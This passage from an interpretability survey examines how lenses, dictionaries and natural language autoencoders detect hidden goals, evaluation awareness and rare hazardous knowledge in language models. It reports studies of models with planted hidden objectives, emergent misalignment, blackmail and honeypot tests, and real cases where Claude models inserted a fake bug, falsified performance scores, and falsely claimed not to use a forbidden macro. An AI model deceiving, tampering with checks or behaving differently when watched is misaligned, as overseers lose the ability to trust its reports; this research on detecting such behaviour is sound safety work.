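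The lens may also miss behaviour that has become automatic. In an experiment summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

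*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to extend the vocabulary to longer phrases. The method proposes phrases using the source text and a clue about the first token, then ranks them against the activation. This should help with "prompt injection", but it may help less with a goal that never appears in the text, since the method can only rank phrases it has proposed.

### Natural language autoencoders

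A tool that writes whole sentences avoids the single-word limit. The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a short explanation $z$. A reconstructor (AR) receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

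$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

The idea is that an explanation which lets the reconstructor recover the activation must contain much of the same information. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

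This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of text that Claude had written, which gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language, then raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8. Like an SAE, an NLA is trained to minimise average error, so training does little to reward descriptions of content that is rarely present.

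### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Haiku model with the hidden objective to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd preferences were documented flaws in reward models, not just notice a preference such as the one for chocolate. Another Claude model graded the final reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grader's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

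The NLA's training text contained none of the documents about the Oxford study. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA still won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, ten attempts would give agents with the NLA a 72–80% chance of at least one win, and agents without it at most 26%. But the auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

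In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for its response, and found one that described the behaviour as exploiting known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, for which the generic SAE had no feature, but it did not help them find more of those behaviours. When agents could search the pretraining text that contained the synthetic documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

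The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, and its explanations might have mentioned the study whatever the activation contained. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its explanations described individual biases and did not mention reward models. If the verbalizer were just repeating what it had learned in training, the layer should have made little difference. Earlier work had also found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model but not in later layers.

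Models trained to conceal a secret word provide better evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models that had been further trained to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", using verbalizers trained only on the original models. The explanations named a model's own secret word at 14–27% of positions, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the further-trained one. Explanations of the difference revealed most of the secret words. Even before a model generated any tokens, they could reveal what it had been trained to do, because the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. A change introduced by training can evidently be present nearly everywhere, as "reward" was in the arithmetic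 question.

These secrets are common words, so the experiments show that an NLA can find a common concept in an unusual place. The concept in the Oxford study is closer to rare, and the NLA's output sometimes named it explicitly.

Good reconstruction is still weak evidence that an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) describes an NLA whose starting point was deliberately full of implausible claims. After training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Presumably the reconstructor had learned to decode the implausible claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false details in their own explanations, though claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. An NLA is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers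 have to check them by other means.

### Misaligned characters from pretraining

The strongest evidence that misalignment can reuse common concepts comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about car maintenance. The model then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

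To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining text. They then ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misbehaviour.

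One feature, called the "toxic persona", stood out. In pretraining text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The increase in its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other most influential features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

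The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, including bad ones. When a model is trained to give bad car advice, an easy way to do so is to become more like a malicious character, which also gives malicious answers on unrelated topics, such as banks. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains little information, so it would be surprising if this training could create a malicious character from scratch.

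Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned, while adding a single feature's direction to Gemma 3 could make 62% misaligned. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active had almost no effect. When they searched a million web pages for text that activates the influential features, they found fan-site pages about villains, stories of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

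These features are probably fairly common. If the frequency rule from Claude carries over, a feature in GPT-4o's dictionary should represent something that occurs at least roughly 500 times per billion tokens, and a feature in Gemma 2's 131,000-feature dictionary should represent something that occurs about 7,600 times. Among the influential features, how often a feature fires had no statistically significant correlation (0.17) with how much misalignment it could cause.

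But this method has a limitation similar to the lens's. A dictionary trained on pretraining text can show that an existing feature has become more active, but it can't show a direction that the bad training created. Vetter and colleagues note this and suggest looking for new features with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two versions of a model together. The effect of adding and subtracting features makes it likely that existing characters matter a great deal, but something new could matter too.

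A malicious character is also much less specific than a goal. "Behave like a villain" describes a type that appears in thousands of stories, whereas "exploit the flaws listed in the Oxford study" describes one plan. A generic dictionary had a feature for the villain but not for the plan. Hidden goals therefore seem to be rarer the more specific they are, much like topics.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that broad features can still give early warning of narrower problems. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while clear misbehaviour appeared only at 25–75%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on their main test for misalignment. An auditor who saw this increased activity would know that something was wrong, but not which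 goal the model had learned.

### Can planted goals stand in for unplanned ones?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to have a flaw, and the training method affects how easy the flaw is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, and the difficulty also depended on how the models were trained not to confess. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that results depend strongly on the training method, and warn that adding a flaw after the main training may make it unrealistically easy to find.

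Narrow training pushes a model in one direction thousands of times and changes little else, so the change shows up everywhere, even when the model is multiplying 17 by 23. *AuditBench* notes that concerning behaviour might emerge more diffusely elsewhere than in its own models. Wang and colleagues concede that one would expect the misaligned representations to be among the most obvious changes in their experiments. They also knew in advance what misbehaviour to look for. A real developer would compare models before and after long and varied training, in which a new goal might be one change among many.

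Synthetic documents give these tools a further advantage because they describe the flaw in words. Both misaligned models that Gurnee and colleagues examined had been trained on such documents. A model trained on text about "reward model biases" is likely to represent its behaviour in those terms, and a tool that produces words will find them. If a model slowly learned the same behaviour from rewards alone, it might never connect that behaviour with any phrase. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

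A few examples arose without anyone planting them. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a real flaw in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

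These cases all involve common concepts, and they suggest that the tools are not limited to planted flaws. But nobody knows the true intention, so the readings can't be checked against it. The researchers also picked the cases partly because the behaviour was already suspicious, so the list would miss intentions with no recognisable words attached. And each case is a single dishonest act rather than a goal that persists across conversations.

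Planted goals are therefore a reasonable test of whether a tool works at all, but success rates on them probably overstate how well the tool would find goals that weren't planted. Planted goals may also make hidden goals look more like combinations of common words than they really are. A useful next experiment would be to repeat the reward-hacking study without the synthetic documents, let the model discover the cheats itself, and see whether "fake" and "trick" still appear.

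## How often do models represent that they are being tested?

The word "fake" can appear in a model's activations because the model is about to fake something, or because it represents its surroundings as fake, for instance when a set of company emails looks too neatly arranged to be real. The second case involves *situational knowledge*, which is the information a model has about its own circumstances: that it is an AI, which model it is, whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and who is watching. Evaluation awareness is the part of this knowledge that concerns tests.

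Facts about a particular new model should be very rare in its pretraining text, most of which was written before the model existed, so the model has to learn them from later training or the prompt, or infer them. More general ideas are common, because people have written about exams, hoaxes and actors for centuries, and about robots for about a hundred years. If a model represents "I am being tested" by combining ideas like these, every part of that state is common even though the combination is not.

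### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested without saying so. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to explain each token's activation in words. They flagged a transcript if a grading model found a reference to a test in at least one explanation.

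According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. It flagged less than 1% of real claude.ai chats, which came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats.

The last figure doesn't cover all real use. In internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged 2 of 50 (4%), though both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% rate as a rough noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test.

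All of these are shares of transcripts with at least one hit in 50 tries, so the signal is much less common per token. If a fraction $q$ of response tokens carry it, and hits are independent,

$$\text{share of transcripts flagged} = 1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

A share of 26% then requires a hit on about one token in 170, 16% on one in 290, and 1% on one in 5,000. (Hits probably cluster, in which case the true fractions are higher.)

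The grader reads fifty explanations per transcript and could also wrongly flag any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. But a grader that wrongly flagged just 1% of explanations would flag about 40% of transcripts. Since this one flagged under 1% of chats, it must make this mistake very rarely on ordinary conversation. It might make it more often on benchmark problems, whose explanations often describe exam formats.

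What should count as awareness is also debatable. The explanation "Consistent with swebench task format" counted, and so did one that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions). A teacher can recognise an old exam question without thinking she is sitting the exam, and some of the 26% may likewise be recognition of a familiar benchmark rather than awareness of being tested.

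The NLA can also undercount awareness. In the blackmail test, where Claude learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, the NLA explanations showed less awareness of being tested than Claude openly stated. They covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations for tokens right next to Claude's open statement did not mention a test.

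The measurements change as expected when researchers alter a model's activations or make test questions more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction that represents testing to the activations, which raised measured awareness of being tested on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite benchmark questions as realistic requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the drops were within noise.

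*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated these checks with a much simpler score from the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. The score is the reading for "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average reading for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". It changed in the same directions as in the original checks, and it separated positions the NLA flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853.

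The rates seem good enough for comparing conditions, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. They don't measure how strongly Claude represents that it is being tested, and choosing 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised all of them.

### A firing frequency needs a set of inputs

Evaluation awareness is rare in claude.ai chats and fairly common on SWE-bench Verified. The rate also depends on whether we count turns or transcripts. In auditing transcripts, the NLA flagged 198 of about 94,000 places where Opus 4.6 began a turn, or 0.2%. At that rate, if each transcript had 50 such places and flags were independent, about 10% of transcripts would get at least one flag.

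This matters when researchers choose text for training a dictionary. Web text almost never casts the model as an assistant being tested, so the state should hardly ever occur there. If it occurs in one user chat in 10,000, on one of the chat's 1,000 tokens, it occurs 100 times per billion tokens. That is barely above the frequency at which the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has a 50% chance of learning a concept, so even that dictionary might miss the state.

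If 1% of the chats were replaced with test transcripts of the same length, and 26% of those contained the state once, the total would rise to about 2,700 occurrences per billion, which is more than enough even for the smallest dictionary. If the rule for words also holds for states like this one, researchers could solve the problem by adding a small amount of test data. They would have to guess that tests were worth adding, but that is much easier than guessing the subject of a hidden goal.

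The NLA detected test awareness in Opus 4.6 even though its training data included very little of that model under test. About 95% of the training text resembled pretraining text, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. This may have worked because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, which had already learned about AI evaluations. Test awareness may also consist mostly of familiar ideas, such as a constructed scenario or an attempt at manipulation.

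### Suppressing "fake" and "fictional"

The best evidence that familiar ideas are involved comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one, using an SAE trained on a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On tests for misalignment, several features related to fakery were much more active in the final version. Anthropic labelled the four most notable "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The last fires on discussions of AI safety and on websites such as LessWrong.

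All four features represent topics that people write about. Their activity barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents, so looking only at web text would have missed their growth. One set of tests, called synthetic honeypots, uses invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The researchers measured the features on the prompt alone in these tests, so Claude's own remarks about a test could not have activated them. Choosing these four involved some judgement, since the lists of features that had grown most also included features for sexual role-play and for the colons after field names in data files.

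Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model. The exaggerated model scores each possible next token as

$$\text{amplified score} = \text{new score} + \alpha \, (\text{new score} - \text{old score})$$

If the new model scores a token at 3 and the old one scored it at 2, then $\alpha = 1$ gives a score of 4. In one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 did not call a test, the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. The suspicion may have slightly affected the token scores even before amplification.

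To test whether these representations influence behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions at every token. Ten were dictionary features, including the four above and others for fantasy, imagination and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested and a statement that it is talking with a user. In a separate experiment on the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "mock" and "benchmark".

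| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Responses that normally mention a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0 of 100 | 0 to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 of 50 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | none | none |
| Blackmail | 71% | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

(The first column shows that open awareness also varies enormously between tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gave a figure of about 13% for how often the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer, and any overall figure like that depends on the mix of tests.)

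In one honeypot, a compliance scan is about to reveal that the assistant has been sharing its company's techniques with students. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to delete the incriminating files, and in the published example it refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction that represents being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. So the model may have refused originally partly because it represented the scenario as a test, even though it didn't say so.

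Suppressing ten random features with equally strong steering produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, which suggests that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the misbehaviour. A more specific objection is that a model that can't represent fakery may become easier to fool. "Fake" also tops the lens readings when Claude Opus 4.5 reads fabricated search results and treats them as an attack. Most of the misbehaviour after suppression was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, as we would expect from a more gullible model. This objection applies less to the direction for testing than to the one for fake or suspicious content.

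Evaluation awareness also can't be the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in these tests. With that awareness suppressed, it still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 of 180 responses, mostly because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. Without any suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test merely reminds the model of its ethical principles, and found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

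The features also predict the model's behaviour poorly when nobody intervenes on its activations. Anthropic took 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Activity in the four features distinguished good from bad behaviour in the remaining responses only slightly better than chance. A monitor built from these features would therefore be weak, even though suppressing them has a clear effect.

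Awareness of being evaluated can also affect a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 a reward formula that favoured even numbers, then had a user ask for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations included both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned the edited text back into an activation, and steered the model with the difference, which made it give odd numbers more often. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

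### Do probes detect tests or only their format?

Monitoring evaluation awareness with a linear probe would take far less compute than using an NLA, which generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes by subtracting a model's average activation in deployment contexts (ordinary use) from its average in testing contexts. Using six training sets and 80 layers, they built 480 probes and kept the best one for each set. To rule out shortcuts, they compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

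Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that these probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on. Devbunova also cites Chaudhary and colleagues, who used probes to measure evaluation awareness in open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that it grew with model size according to a power law.

Devbunova's objection is that test prompts and real prompts look different. Benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions and tidy word problems, whereas users type whatever they like. To separate the purpose of a prompt from its format, Devbunova assembled four kinds of prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmarks and chats, and another learned from all four kinds. The table gives the share that each probe classified as a test at one layer:

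| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark. It did not classify user prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone, but it nearly always did when they were turned into multiple-choice questions. Probes on other layers gave similar results. If the probes in the scaling study worked in the same way, that study's power law might show only that larger models represent formats more distinctly.

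Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose if its training data separate purpose from format. But the second probe could have learned to recognise the sources of its data instead, because all its examples of real use started as prompts from one collection of user chats, and all its conversational tests came from one dialogue dataset. It also classified all 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as real use, although researchers wrote them for safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probes, by contrast, consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The probes were built on different models, but their results should not differ this much if they detect the same state.

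Matched pairs are a better solution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task as a user's request and as a test, in the same style and with the same length and topic, which removes most of the difference in format. The paper then tested the probe on four separate datasets, including real chats and school maths problems. But the test versions of the prompts can refer explicitly to a benchmark or test, so the probe might learn to detect talk about tests. A teacher's request for help writing an exam could then set it off, much as conversations about designing evaluations set off the NLA.

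The suppression experiments are more convincing than the probes on this point, because there is no obvious reason why suppressing a direction that represented only multiple-choice formatting would affect whether Claude deletes evidence. But the experiments used different models from the probes, so they don't show that the directions found in open models have similar effects.

### Robots, entrapment and ghosts

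Situational knowledge also includes a model's knowledge that it is an AI. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?". They listed the most active dictionary features and removed any that were also active when they asked about the weather.

The features that remained represent, among other things:

- robots and androids
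- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- ghosts, souls and angels
- being trapped or confined
- employees in service jobs
- people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional

All of these features came from the smallest of the three dictionaries, which had none of Claude's chats in its training text. An AI system answering questions about its feelings was a new situation, but the model seems to have represented it with old themes. The ideas that make up this part of situational knowledge are common in text.

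Templeton and colleagues warn against reading these features as signs of consciousness or bad intentions. A model might use a feature for emotions to write that it has none, or a feature for dangerous AI to write that its developers trained it to be harmless. The list also includes a feature for statements that machines lack human qualities, which fits this more ordinary explanation.

Another feature was especially active across many prompts in Claude's chat format. In ordinary text, it fires on dialogue, such as an interview, and on the idea of an assistant, such as a secretary. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it plays an important part in Claude's persona. When they held it at minus two times its maximum activation and asked "Who are you?", Claude stopped describing itself as an AI made by Anthropic and said it was a person who was there to help.

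### Does any feature mean "this model"?

None of the features above refers specifically to Claude 3 Sonnet. The assistant feature also fires on other assistants. The list also included a feature for words like "I" and "me", but it fires no matter who is speaking. The model might represent itself by combining the features for "I", "assistant" and "AI".

A more specific feature could still exist. Its absence from the 2024 dictionary is only weak evidence against one, because a dictionary trained without any of Claude's chats would be unlikely to learn a feature that is active only in them. Templeton and colleagues left open which features are active on the tokens that refer to Claude's own identity.

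At the start of a response, the Jacobian lens typically shows generic words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Yet post-training seems to give the assistant a special position among the characters a model can represent. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who said their pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the base model, which had only been pretrained, it showed "pain" and "feels" at the same word.

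Sonnet 4.5 also appears to distinguish its usual character from others. The researchers had it play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before it answered in character, but not when it answered as Claude. The base model did not show this pattern. The same words appeared when Claude's behaviour had drifted during a long conversation, even without an instruction to play a role.

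Another experiment comes closer to a signal about the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had not preferred. The lens showed a strong "BUT" right after the choice, although the model went on to argue for that option 88% of the time. The signal was much weaker when the forced choice was a factual error, or was wrong for someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who chose higher food prices.

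The signal could arise whenever a reply departs from what the model would normally write, even if the model has no feature for "me" and doesn't represent whose preference it is. A feature that meant "this model" should also fire when Claude reads a news story that mentions it by name, and stay inactive when the story is about another company's assistant. One could reasonably look for such a feature with an SAE trained on both chats and news about AI models.

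## Are hazardous technical facts in the tail?

A model can represent its own situation mostly with old ideas, such as tests, robots and assistants. But it can't work out an arbitrary technical detail from general ideas, so it has to learn it from a text that states it. For example, thousands of novels and news stories are about bank robbery, but the combination to one vault might appear only in a single leaked memo.

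Biological weapons and hacking are common themes, and even the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has a feature for biological weapons. The details that would help someone carry out an attack seem to be rarer, like the coffee shops in Chris Olah's argument.

### How much text is about hazardous biology?

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to stop models from learning hazardous biology by removing documents about it before training. The filter also gives a rough measure of how common the subject is in the training data.

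The researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 research papers that specialists had judged to be close to hazardous topics. They then searched 410 million web documents for these terms, and 8.42% contained two or more. Most of these documents were probably harmless, because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A second stage used a classifier to screen the flagged documents and keep those it rated safe. At the most lenient setting, the two stages removed only 0.94% of the collection.

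That is still about 3.9 million documents in a collection of roughly 500 billion tokens. If each document mentions the subject once, the subject occurs about 7,700 times per billion tokens. This is 93 times the frequency at which the largest Claude dictionary has an even chance of containing a feature for a word.

A single fact would reach that threshold only if about one in 93 of those documents stated it. Basic facts about how viruses reproduce may well be that common. But a finding that appears in 400 of the documents occurs only 0.8 times per billion tokens, which is about 100 times too rare. Many of the details that matter most must be even rarer.

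These numbers are rough. The filter matches documents from a whole field of research with many peaceful uses, so it overstates how common dangerous material is. The lenient classifier probably missed some relevant documents. Neither error is likely to change the conclusion that the theme is common but most of the specific facts are rare.

### Do models learn facts this rare?

If models couldn't learn such rare facts, they couldn't pass them on to anyone. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied how the number of relevant training documents affects what a model knows. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55%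 when there were around 10,000. (The counts are generous. In a sample of 300 of these documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.)

To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. They also found that largely the same facts are rare in different collections of web text, so gathering more text of the same kind would not help much. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

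No current model is close to that size, but newer models know many rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between storing a fact and recalling it. In its tests, a model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. To show recall, the model has to answer questions about the fact without the passage.

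Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a much larger gap. Letting it reason first improved recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

A model's failure to answer a direct question about a hazardous topic is only weak reassurance, because the model may still have the fact. A user who knows enough to provide the right context could retrieve it more easily than a beginner.

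Even the least visited Wikipedia pages cover things that somebody thought worth an article. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. One kind of question asks for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and something connected with their work. At the most obscure level, the best models answered about 22–28% of questions correctly, probably with some lucky guesses. This level is hard partly by design, because Li sorted the questions by which of six models could answer them and put the ones that even the strongest model missed in the last level.

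Across 93 open models, Li found that a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Newer models did not store noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size, although they have become much better at reasoning. Models therefore continue to gain obscure facts as they get larger, but there is no sign that better training methods allow small models to catch up.

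Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for academic references on 24 topics and scored the accuracy of the references. In 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that they fitted to the data. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.22 higher, while a topic with ten times as many works adds about 0.08. By this estimate, a model needs only about 2.3 times as many parameters to compensate for a topic that is ten times rarer. But the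 models chose which references to list and probably picked the best-known ones, so the estimate may be too optimistic for obscure facts.

The proposed explanation is based on superposition. Each fact has a direction, and its signal grows stronger the more often the fact appears in training. Interference from other facts creates noise proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. The model can recall a fact if its signal is stronger than the noise. Quadrupling $N$ halves the noise, so the model can recall rarer facts. The data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others. If it is right, rare facts are weak as well as infrequent, and both properties make an SAE more likely to leave them out.

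*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) provides some evidence that the most dangerous facts are not the rarest. The benchmark is a widely used set of multiple-choice tests of knowledge related to weapons. Its developers kept 122 biosecurity questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. If the private facts were much rarer, the models would probably have scored lower on them, although lucky guesses and clues in the answer options could hide some of the difference.

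The range of facts that a model knows but a dictionary misses should widen as models grow, unless dictionaries grow with them.

### Removing the documents

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* show the effect of removing the rare facts from training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion came from a final stage with more scientific text and instructions. They tested for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, whose public questions cover harmless knowledge closely related to it.

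| Filter | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Term list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the filtered models had learned almost nothing that helped them when the options were hidden. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. The scores with options shown are harder to interpret because the options probably still contained some clues. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them from the options alone. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and scores often went up. They suspect that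 the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better without learning the facts.

The main tests did not include a model trained with the most lenient filter, which removed 0.94% of documents, so it is unclear whether removing that few would be enough. The blocklist-only filter removed about nine times as many.

The filtered models also seem to have lacked the knowledge, rather than merely not expressing it. They were slow to learn it even during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant research. By comparison, a method that suppresses knowledge after training soon stopped working, even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. However, the filtered models still understood the subject well enough to do well when they were given a paper's abstract that contained the answer.

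Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. This fits the distinction between particular facts and themes, because a developer can remove most of the papers that contain a laboratory finding but could hardly remove every text that might teach a model what cruelty is.

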